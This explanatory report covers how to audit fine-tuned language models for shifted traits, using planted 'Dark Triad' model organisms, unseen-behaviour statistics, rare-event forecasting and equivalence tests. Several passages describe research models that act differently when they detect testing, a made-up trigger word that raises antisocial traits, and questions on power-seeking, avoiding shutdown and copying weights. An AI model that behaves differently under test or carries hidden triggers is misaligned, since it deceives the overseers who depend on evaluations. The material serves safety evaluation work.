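Mutation testing can assess a panel without a complete list of traits. A developer can fine-tune several copies of a model so that each has a known trait shift, then count how many the panel flags. The developer should also include control fine-tunes with no planted shift, and testers should not know which copies are which. The share of controls that the panel flags is its false-alarm rate.

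Researchers call models with deliberately planted faults "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. Lulla, Collins and colleagues made 56 fine-tunes of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta for *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026). The Dark Triad personality traits are narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain).

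The researchers took statements from psychological questionnaires and trained the models to strongly agree or strongly disagree with each one, whichever answer would score highest for the trait. The training sets were small, with 36 statements for Machiavellianism and about 140 for all three traits combined. The researchers adjusted some statements so that half of the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", which kept the models from just learning to agree. For comparison, they also trained models to give the opposite answers.

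The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models a different questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores across the seven original models and their fine-tunes.

| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
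| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Each kind of training raised all three traits. Narcissistic training raised psychopathy more than narcissism, by 1.20 points compared with 1.04. Training also changed behaviour in other tests. In moral dilemmas where even the consequences did not justify the harm, the original models chose the harmful action 22% of the time, compared with 44% for the models trained on all three traits. The narcissistic models told the most lies for their own benefit.

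These results show that planting a strong shift in one trait can take little effort, but that other traits usually shift with it. If a panel flags a model that was made narcissistic, it may have detected the model's psychopathy instead. Such models are still useful as test cases because accidental shifts can also affect several traits at once, but the developer should record which trait triggered the flag.

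The developer must also check that each shift occurred. Scores varied widely among Lulla and colleagues' models, with a standard deviation of 1.27 for psychopathy after psychopathic training, so some models may have changed little. A fine-tuned model that did not change is like an equivalent mutant, since there is no shift for the panel to detect. The check has to use tests outside the panel, because if the developer assumes that training failed whenever the panel detects nothing, the panel will appear to catch every shift.

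Lulla and colleagues mostly tested their models in formats close to the training. The models rated statements or chose between two actions, so the study does not show how narcissistic they would be in an ordinary conversation about a business plan. The training answers were also as extreme as the questionnaires allowed. A panel that detects such models could still miss a rise in flattery from 1% to 2% of replies, so a developer should plant weak shifts as well as strong ones when testing the panel.

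Companies that offer fine-tuning may also block some kinds of training. The researchers had to drop 20 of the 64 psychopathy statements for OpenAI's models because those statements violated OpenAI's usage policies. An outside tester may therefore be unable to train the most dangerous traits into a closed model.

### An example with 40 planted shifts

Suppose a developer plants 40 trait shifts, each in a separate copy of a model, and the panel flags 34 of them, or 85% (the figures are invented). Thirty of the shifts are in traits on the panel's list, and the panel flags all of them. It flags only four of the other ten, which are in traits not on the list.

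The panel can flag an unlisted trait because a shift in one trait often moves others. For example, training a model to be contemptuous might also lower its score for politeness, which the panel tests. Some of the four detections could also be false alarms. If the panel flags 10% of control fine-tunes, it would flag one of the ten copies on average by chance, and four or more only about 1% of the time. If it flags 40% of controls, the four detections are no evidence that it can find unlisted traits.

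The 40% result for unlisted traits matters more than the overall 85%. The developer already had reason to expect the panel to find shifts in traits it was built to measure, but still needs to know how well the panel detects shifts that nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of planted shifts. If the developer had planted 10 listed traits and 30 unlisted ones, and the panel's detection rate for each kind had stayed the same, it would have flagged all 10 listed traits and 12 of the unlisted ones, or 55% of the total. A developer could raise the overall figure just by planting a larger share of listed traits.

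Ten copies are too few for a precise estimate. With 4 of 10 detected, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 12% to 74%. More planted shifts would narrow the interval, but each requires a separate fine-tune and panel run. A first round with 50 traits takes 115,000 replies per model, so testing 40 copies would take 4.6 million.

The developer can reuse the same replies to estimate how well the panel detects unlisted traits, by ignoring the scores for one listed trait at a time. If the panel still flags the flattering copy without the flattery scores, the shift has shown up in the scores for other traits. Doing this for all 30 listed traits gives 30 more results without any new training. These results may be too favourable, because people who draw up a panel often include several related traits, and a trait that nobody listed may have no related traits on the panel.

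The developer can use each set of unlisted traits only once. After seeing which six shifts the panel missed, the panel's designers will naturally add tests for them. This improves the panel but puts those traits on the list, so the developer will need new traits to measure its performance on unlisted ones again. It helps if a separate team chooses the new traits and keeps them secret until the test.

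### Someone still has to imagine the shift

The panel did not include the ten traits in the example, but somebody had to think of them to plant them, so they are likely to be easy to name, such as contempt or jealousy. Hardly anyone would have planted a fondness for goblins before users complained about GPT-5.1. A panel that flags 40% of the unlisted traits a second team can imagine may flag a smaller share of those nobody has imagined.

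Planted shifts also arise differently from accidental ones. Lulla and colleagues trained their models directly on statements about the traits they wanted, whereas an accidental shift is a side effect of training for something else. A developer can make the test more realistic by reproducing known accidents, such as the emergent misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code can produce, but the test would still leave out accidents that no one has discovered.

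Creating software mutants takes less imagination because tools do it mechanically. A tool can replace > with ≥ throughout a program without anyone predicting what will go wrong, and a test catches the mutant if the result differs from the expected one. A developer could similarly fine-tune models on randomly chosen datasets without aiming at any trait. But nearly every fine-tune changes some answers, and most of the changes are harmless or intended. Someone would have to read the answers and recognise an unwanted trait in them to count the shifts that the panel missed.

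## Can the amount still undiscovered be estimated?

People who read a model's replies will find only some of its unwanted behaviours, but they can estimate how many they have missed from how often they found each one. Ecologists estimate unseen species the same way. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, wanted to know how many new species he would catch in another two. The more species a collector has caught only once, the more there probably are that he hasn't caught at all.

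*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods to fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it millions of randomly altered inputs to make it crash. Böhme treats each path that an input takes through the program's code as a species. An audit of a language model can likewise treat each kind of unwanted behaviour as a species.

### Behaviours that appear only once

Suppose auditors read 10,000 randomly chosen replies from a fine-tuned model, without a list of behaviours to look for. They find 60 kinds of unwanted behaviour, of which 12 appear in only one reply each and 6 in two replies each (these figures are invented). They want to know the missing mass, the probability that the next reply will show a kind they have not seen.

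Imagine that they had set one of the 10,000 replies aside and read only the other 9,999. The last reply would show them something new only if its behaviour appeared nowhere else, and that is true of 12 replies. A reply set aside at random would therefore be new to them with a probability of 12 in 10,000, and the next reply should have almost the same chance. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

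missing mass ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

Here f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared once and n is the number of replies. With only 12 such kinds, the estimate is rough, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.02% to 0.22%. At 0.12%, the auditors would have to read about 830 more replies, on average, to find a new kind. A million replies to users would include about 1,200 with behaviour that the audit had not found. This estimate covers all the undiscovered kinds together, unlike the rule of three, which gives an upper limit on the rate of one named behaviour.

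The estimate is too high if one reply shows several new kinds at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program whose hundredth test is the first to enter a long branch of the code. The number of code parts that have run only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimate becomes 1,021 / 100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the tests that run at least one such part. The example has three, which gives an estimate of 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was one-fifth as large as the usual estimate's. If the 12 behaviours in the audit came from only eight replies, their method would estimate the missing mass at 0.08%.

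### How many kinds remain?

A missing mass of 0.12% could come from a dozen undiscovered kinds or from thousands. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound on their number that also uses f₂, the number of kinds that appeared twice:

unseen kinds ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 12² / (2 × 6) = 12

The model therefore has at least about 72 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The formula can be derived from a simple case in which all the rare kinds are equally common and each appears λ times, on average, in 10,000 replies. By the Poisson distribution, the numbers of kinds that appear zero times, once and twice are in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. Twice as many kinds appeared once as appeared twice, so λ is 1, and the number of unseen kinds should equal the number that appeared once. The two estimates agree, because 12 kinds that each occur in one reply in 10,000 have a combined rate of 0.12%.

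The result is only a lower bound because some kinds may be much rarer than others. Suppose the model also has 1,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 million replies. An audit of 10,000 replies would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them, so the auditors would usually get the same counts and still estimate 12. But these kinds would add only 0.001 percentage points to the missing mass. An audit can therefore estimate how often users will meet undiscovered behaviour much better than it can estimate how many kinds there are.

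Auditors can also predict what they would gain by reading m more replies. If f₀ is the estimated number of unseen kinds, a formula that Böhme takes from ecology gives:

new kinds = f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n × f₀ + f₁))^m]

This predicts between seven and eight new kinds in another 10,000 replies, and the missing mass should fall to about 0.04%. Ecologists usually avoid predicting beyond twice the original sample size. If the estimate of f₀ is too low, the prediction will be too.

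### Comparing two auditors

All these calculations assume that auditors notice every unwanted behaviour in the replies they read. Two auditors can check this by reading the same replies separately and comparing their lists. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

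Suppose one auditor finds 30 kinds and the other finds 24, with 18 in common (invented figures). The second auditor found 18 of the first auditor's 30 kinds, or 60%. If that auditor also found 60% of all the kinds in the replies, the 24 kinds are 60% of the total:

total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the auditors found 36 kinds, so they probably missed about four.

The formula assumes that the kinds one auditor finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, some behaviours are obvious to everyone and others are subtle. Suppose the replies contain 60 kinds, of which 15 are so obvious that both auditors find all of them. The first auditor also finds 15 of the 45 subtle kinds and the second finds 9, with 3 in common, the number expected by chance. The auditors again have 30 and 24 kinds with 18 in common, so the formula again gives 40, but they have missed 24 kinds instead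 of the four this estimate implies. Using two copies of the same language model as auditors would probably make the problem worse, because they are likely to overlook the same things.

The estimate can also be too high. If one auditor writes "flattery" and the other writes "excessive praise", someone may count one behaviour as two. Missing five of the 18 matches this way would raise the estimated total from 40 to 55.

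### How accurate are the estimates for software?

Böhme illustrates the method with a week-long run of a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. The estimated totals in this table use Chao's formula.

| Time | Paths found | Paths taken once | Paths taken twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 6,370 |
| 24 hours | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 5,392 | not given | not given | 5,408 |

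The estimate after 12 hours was probably too high, even though the formula is meant to give a lower bound. The estimate after 24 hours was certainly too low, since the fuzzer went on to find 5,392 paths. Meanwhile, the missing mass fell from about 7 in a million inputs to less than 1 in a million. No input crashed the program, and a crash would have counted as a new kind, so the missing mass was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

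Böhme then ran the fuzzer ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours each. For four of them, the estimated total came within 10% of the final estimate in the first 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours. But nobody knows how many paths these programs have, so Böhme compared the earlier estimates with the one at the end of each run. The error would therefore have shrunk towards the end of a run even if the final estimate was wrong. For libxml2, which reads XML documents, the results at 48 hours imply a total of about 9,900 paths on average, but after 800 hours the fuzzer had found 10,846.

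Estimates of the missing mass were more consistent. Ten runs on the same program agreed to within about a factor of ten, though their estimates could still share an error.

One source of error is that the fuzzer adapts its search to what it finds. It keeps inputs that reach new code and varies them further, so an input that gets past an obstacle can lead to a whole new part of the program. After ten minutes on libjpeg-turbo, the tests had run 70.5% of the program's statements. The formula predicted that this would rise to 71.7% by 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. A similar underestimate could occur if testers discovered that a model misbehaves when asked for Python code and then wrote many more prompts of that kind.

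Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, analyse this problem and propose estimators that account for it. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, report that estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach tend to be too low, and suggest that adaptive search may be one reason. They plan to compare adaptive fuzzers with purely random ones.

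Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, plan to generate artificial programs where they know how much code a test can reach. They also propose grouping the same inputs to 32 real programs into shorter or longer periods, such as 15 or 60 minutes, which should make little difference to a reliable estimate. Both papers are registered reports, which describe an experiment before its results, so neither shows how large the error is or how much of it comes from adaptation.

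Developers can avoid this bias by basing the estimates on a fixed random sample of replies and letting testers follow up their discoveries in a separate search.

### Forecasting a rare behaviour that has a name

When developers already know which behaviour worries them, they can use other methods to estimate how rare it is. A prompt that has drawn only harmless replies may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this chance for each prompt in a small test and use the highest values to predict what a much larger set of prompts would contain.

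Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance (invented figures). The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third, as the prompts became ten times rarer. The method assumes that it will keep falling by the same proportion:

| How rare the prompt is | Its chance of drawing a harmful reply | Source |
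|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | at least 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | at least 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | at least 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | at least 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test. If p is a prompt's chance of drawing the behaviour and one prompt in n has a chance at least that high, the line is:

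ln(1/n) = a × [−ln(−ln p)] + b

The test results determine a and b. The researchers justify the line with extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows.

Their main experiment used up to 100,000 computer-generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast what they would find in a set of 10,000 or more. They mostly measured the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it, because they could calculate this from the model's word probabilities without sampling thousands of replies. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

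| What they forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance for any prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a given chance | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply overall | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The line is clearly better than the bell curve, but a factor of 50 is still a large error. Some forecasts must have been very far off, because 72% of the forecasts of the highest chance were within a factor of ten. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

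Forecasts were closer in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a key word anywhere in them. Forecasts of the highest chance of the key word appearing were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, or by 14 points when no prompt in the small test had made that answer the more likely one.

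Jones and colleagues forecast for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, and always drew the large and small sets from the same source. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method would work if users asked different kinds of questions after release. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, chance differences between test sets can also move it considerably.

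### Working towards extreme replies in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that estimates how often a rare event happens by breaking it into a series of more common ones. RareTrap needs only a model's replies and a score for how extreme each reply is. The paper uses it to estimate how often models write replies of at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or repeat themselves almost endlessly.

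For OLMo-3-7B, an open model, they began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 479 tokens. The software made small random changes to the prompts behind those replies and kept a change only if the new reply was still at least that long. In the resulting set of 1,000, the longest tenth had at least 992 tokens, so the software repeated the process from there. In the third set, 38.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability for the original random prompts is the product of the three shares:

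0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.00385, or about 0.4%

This took 2,800 replies. Ordinary sampling would have found about 11 cases in that many, so the method was not essential here. It helps more with rarer events. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it gave an estimate of 0.034% from 3,700 replies, where ordinary sampling would have found about one case.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four set-ups, running RareTrap five times in each. In every set-up, RareTrap's average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from ordinary sampling. They make no claim about the method's accuracy for events much rarer than those they could check this way.

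The probabilities are also a poor guide to real use. The software built each prompt from 40 tokens, using random numbers and a second language model's internal map of its vocabulary. Changing the second model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. With the same second model, the estimated rate of very long replies among ten open models ranged from 0.13% for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models to 100% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Such figures can help developers compare models on the same unusual prompts, but the researchers warn against treating them as rates that users would experience.

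Both methods require someone to name the behaviour and decide how to score it. A developer could use them to learn how often a model writes endless replies, but not to discover an unexpected tendency to mention goblins.

### What an audit needs

An estimate of the missing mass, like the rule of three, applies only to replies similar to those in the sample. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers, comparing them to a net that cannot catch animals smaller than its mesh. Deployment simulation can supply more realistic replies before release.

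Auditors must also be able to recognise behaviour they have never seen before. If they mark only the traits on a panel, they will never record a new kind. Once every listed trait has appeared at least twice, f₁ and the estimated missing mass will both be zero, however strangely the model behaves. Comparing two auditors helps only with behaviours that at least one of them might notice. A developer can also slip replies with odd, invented behaviours into the sample and count how many the auditors flag, but this tests only for oddities that somebody has imagined.

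Auditors may get better at spotting unusual behaviour as they read, so they may notice a behaviour in the last thousand replies that they overlooked in the first thousand. That behaviour will appear rarer than it is, which can make f₁ too high. Auditors can correct this by rechecking the whole sample against their final list of behaviours before they count.

Finally, the auditors need a consistent rule for what counts as a new kind of behaviour. In the audit of 10,000 replies, suppose they decide that six of the 12 behaviours that appeared once are versions of more common ones. The missing mass falls from 0.12% to 0.06%, and the estimated number of unseen kinds falls from 12 to 3. If they instead split one behaviour that appeared 20 times into 20 kinds, one for each subject the user asked about, f₁ rises to 32. The missing mass rises to 0.32% and the estimate of unseen kinds to 85, although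 the replies are the same. To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, auditors should fix the rule in advance and apply it to both sets of replies without knowing which model produced each reply.

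## Can any finite trait panel certify a fine-tune?

After testing, a customer or regulator will still ask whether a fine-tune is safe to use, and the developer may want to answer with a certificate, which could take one of three forms. A blanket certificate would state that no trait, tested or untested, has shifted more than a trivial amount. A margin certificate would state that the listed traits shifted less than specified amounts on specified kinds of prompts. A conditional approval would state that the model is acceptable to release as long as the developer keeps monitoring it and can withdraw it.

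A finite panel can support a margin certificate and supply part of the evidence for a conditional approval, but it cannot support a blanket certificate for a chatbot.

### Too many inputs to test

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The best-known version of this remark is in his *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). In the lecture, he used the example of a computer at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 multiplications a second, trying each one once would have taken about 30,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases.

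*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception: if a program has only a few possible inputs, testers can try them all. Similarly, if a chatbot can only choose among 40 approved replies, someone can read all 40 and confirm that none flatters the user. An ordinary language model also has a finite number of possible prompts, because prompt length is limited, but there are too many to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different prompts of just 100 tokens.

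Dijkstra's solution was to look inside the machine. An engineer who understands how the multiplier works can argue that if certain cases come out right, all the others must too. Nobody can yet make this argument about a language model's traits. According to *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), it is an open problem to show that a feature inside a model reflects reliably good behaviour and not just a habit that appears in tests.

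### What the impossibility proofs assume

In 1976 the computer scientist William Howden proved more generally that no procedure can generate, for every program, a finite set of tests that is certain to expose a fault if there is one. Such a set always exists, because a faulty program needs only one input that makes it fail, and any input will do for a correct program. The difficulty is finding the failing input without already knowing the fault. Howden's result covers programs with unlimited possible inputs, so it does not strictly apply to a model with a maximum prompt length.

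*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that can both read a program's code and run it, and must decide whether the program will ever perform a forbidden operation. One of the paper's examples counts down from a number d and performs the operation at step 2d + 3. A gatekeeper that watches for 1,000 steps will approve the version with d = 499, which performs the operation at step 1,001. For any longer time limit, a larger d has the same result. Another example answers every input except one, on which it runs forever, so it passes any finite set of tests that omits that input.

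A gatekeeper could catch these two programs by reading their code, but Pérez-Acle proves that no method works for every program. A program might search for a solution to a mathematical puzzle and perform the forbidden operation only if it finds one. Such a program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and no procedure can confirm this for every such puzzle. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by waiting for it to happen, but no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones.

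This proof assumes that programs can run forever with unlimited memory. A language model does limited calculation for each token and stops at a maximum length, so in principle someone could work out everything it might do. Pérez-Acle shows that this is little help in practice. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and a checker that is never wrong may need about that many steps to check it. For 100 bits, at a billion steps a second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

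But this is the worst case, which arises with programs written to defeat a particular checker. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. For the longest programs, checking eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, checking 32 steps missed 0.2%, and checking 128 steps missed none. A fine-tune is not a random program, but developers do not usually design one to defeat a panel. The proof rules out a method that works for every possible model, but it does not show how often a reasonable panel will fail.

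Some language models behave like the program with one exceptional input. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that had learned a made-up word. On a multiple-choice personality test, the model normally scored low for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. With the word in its system prompt, its scores for all three rose to near the top of the scale. A panel without the word in its prompts would have missed this.

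### Different models that pass the same tests

Santos-Grueiro considers models that can pick up clues that they are being tested. If two models behave identically in every tested conversation but differently elsewhere, no test score can show which one a developer has, even if testers repeat the same tests many times.

In a simple simulation, two agents had to cross a grid containing deadly lava. The first always avoided the lava. The second avoided it when it saw plenty of guardrails, and otherwise took a risky shortcut. Every test layout had guardrails, but only half the layouts in simulated real use did. Across 100,000 runs in each setting, the first agent failed 0.009% of the tests and the second failed 0.008%, too small a difference to tell them apart. In simulated real use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

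The theorem is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that two such models exist. How much the theorem matters depends on how often fine-tuning produces them. To show that it can, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, to print "REFUSE" after one fixed instruction, which indicated a test, and "COMPLY" after another, which indicated real use. On new prompts, the model always printed the right word. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, it did so only 15.9% of the time, and two thirds of its outputs contained neither word. Rewording the test would therefore have revealed that this model behaved oddly, but a model with a more robust switch might be harder to detect this way.

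The paper also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × I)

The difference is the largest gap in the probability of any behaviour between tests and real use. *I* measures how much everything the model can observe reveals about whether it is in a test or in real use. If *I* is 0.005 nats, a behaviour's rate can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one point requires an *I* of 0.00005 nats or less. If testers replay a random sample of real prompts under exactly the conditions of real use, *I* is zero and the model must behave the same way on average. This result is the strongest argument for deployment simulation, although old conversations and imperfect copies of the product still give the model some clues that it is being tested.

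### Failures too rare to measure

A developer might try to show that a failure is extremely rare rather than impossible. Butler and Finelli examined this approach in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software that controls an aircraft may need a failure probability of no more than one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

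Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to predict future reliability from the improvement so far. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one bug fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Language models used as judges can also miss the same things, so three judges that each miss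 10% of flattering replies may all miss the same reply much more often than the once in 1,000 that independence would predict.

Safety engineers generally accept that testing has this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the guidance to IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify claims of only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

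Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the same standard takes 1.3 years of testing. Chatbots are in some ways closer to this exception than aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. By the rule of three, showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one reply in a billion takes 3 billion clean replies. At a tenth of a cent per reply (an invented price), that would cost $3 million, which a large company could afford.

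Judging the replies is harder. If the judge wrongly flags one clean reply in 10,000, people will have to review 300,000 clean replies. The prompts must also match real use very closely. If the test omits a kind of conversation that makes up one in a million in real use, and the model always fails on it, the true failure rate will be 1,000 times the rate the test was meant to rule out.

### If traits move together

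None of these arguments shows that panels are useless, and there is a good reason to think that a short panel could reveal more than its list of traits suggests. If fine-tuning moves a model along a few broad dimensions of character, each shift will show up in many traits at once. With one such dimension, the shift in a trait would be:

shift = a × f + e

Here f is how far fine-tuning has moved the model along the dimension, a is how strongly the trait depends on that dimension, and e is any change in the trait that the dimension doesn't explain. If e is always close to zero, measuring one trait lets us work out f and predict the shifts in all the others. With five dimensions, five well-chosen traits could be enough, whether the complete list had 50 traits or 5,000.

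Several experiments support this idea. Lulla and colleagues' antisocial training also shifted the models' empathy scores. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to be evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts when giving advice on one subject showed the same character on others, such as health and car maintenance, although the evil character carried over more weakly than the other two. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) estimated seven traits from a model's internal activity. One kind of fine-tuning raised the readings for impoliteness, apathy, evil and humour by 1.5 to 2.4 standard deviations, while two other kinds left all seven readings within about 0.3 standard deviations of their starting values.

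But e is sometimes large. Betley and colleagues' eight questions missed the rise in discrimination, and no test score revealed ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins. Even the made-up word that raised three antisocial traits to the top of their scales hardly changed openness to experience, so measuring only openness would have shown almost nothing. The word also lowered agreeableness and raised extraversion, and averaging traits that move in opposite directions can hide both shifts.

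A panel can miss a shift whenever the traits it measures stay the same. These cases do not prove that only one trait changed, since nobody has a complete list of traits to check.

The links between traits also depend on the training method. Hunter and colleagues asked whether the effect of training trait A on trait B predicts the effect of training B on A. The rank correlation between the two effects was 0.56 for a form of reinforcement learning but 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning. A developer who trains a model to be spiteful and sees which other traits change will therefore learn little about which harmless-looking fine-tunes would make a model spiteful.

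Developers can also break the link between listed and unlisted traits if they keep adjusting a fine-tune until its panel scores look normal. The listed traits may recover while related, unlisted ones do not. A short panel is good at detecting a broad change in character, such as a general turn towards hostility, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that no single trait has changed.

### Showing that a change is small

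A margin certificate avoids these problems by covering only listed traits and stated kinds of prompts, but it needs a different test from the usual one. The usual test assumes that two models are the same unless the data strongly suggest otherwise, so a developer can get "no significant difference" just by collecting very little data.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the change is at least as large as a chosen margin. The developer must then collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. Regulators use this method for generic drugs. A manufacturer typically has to compare how much of the drug reaches the blood with the amount for the original product, and show that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies between 80% and 125%.

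For a trait, the developer calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change in its rate:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the measured rates for the old and new models, and n is the number of replies from each. The trait passes if the whole interval lies within the margin. For an unwanted trait such as flattery, only the upper limit matters, because a decrease is acceptable. The table shows the results for an invented fine-tune that flatters in 1.2% of replies, up from 1.0%.

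| Replies per model | 90% interval for the change, in percentage points | Does an ordinary test find a change? | Is the rise below 1 point? | Is the rise below 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.89 to +1.29 | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| 3,000 | −0.24 to +0.64 | No | Yes | Not shown |
| 12,000 | −0.02 to +0.42 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 48,000 | +0.09 to +0.31 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With 500 replies from each model, the ordinary test detects no change, but the true rise could still be more than a percentage point. With 48,000 replies from each, the ordinary test detects a change, and the equivalence test shows it is small enough to accept.

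If the true rate of a trait is 1% in both models, a developer needs about 1,200 replies from each for an 80% chance of showing that any rise is below one percentage point. Reducing that margin to half a point takes about 4,900 replies from each, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes about 122,000. Halving the margin quadruples the number of replies needed, so no finite number is enough for a margin of zero.

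If the developer issues a certificate only when every trait passes, a panel with many traits needs more replies because good models will otherwise often fail. With 50 independent traits and an 80% chance of passing each one, an unchanged model would almost never pass them all. To raise its overall chance to 95%, the developer needs about 4,400 replies per trait from each model. The extra replies aren't needed to prevent false passes, since a model with one bad trait can get a certificate only if that trait passes by mistake, which has at most a 5% chance.

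The developer should choose the margins before seeing any results, based on how much harm a rise would do. If flattery starts at 1%, a one-point margin would let it almost double. The developer should also compare each update with a fixed reference model. If ten updates each raise flattery by 0.5 points, each may pass when compared with the version before it, but the total rise is five points. Drug researchers call a similar problem "biocreep", in which each new treatment is slightly worse than the one it was compared with.

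### Approval with conditions

Drug regulators approve drugs before they know everything about them. In the European Union, a company that applies to sell a new medicine must submit a risk management plan. The plan lists known risks, suspected risks and missing information, such as the effects on patient groups the trials left out. It also explains how the company will study these gaps and limit harm in the meantime. For some medicines that meet an urgent need, the EU can grant a conditional authorisation on less complete evidence. The authorisation lasts one year, and the company must show progress on the studies it agreed to do before it can renew.

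Thalidomide returned to use in this way. In 1998 the United States approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, under a programme that registered doctors, pharmacies and patients and required contraception and pregnancy tests for women who could become pregnant. Everyone knew the drug could harm embryos, so the approval depended on controlling who took it.

A developer can apply the same principle with a staged release, giving the new model to a small share of users first and expanding access only if the results are good. Before starting, the developer sets rollback triggers, which are results that will make it return to the old model.

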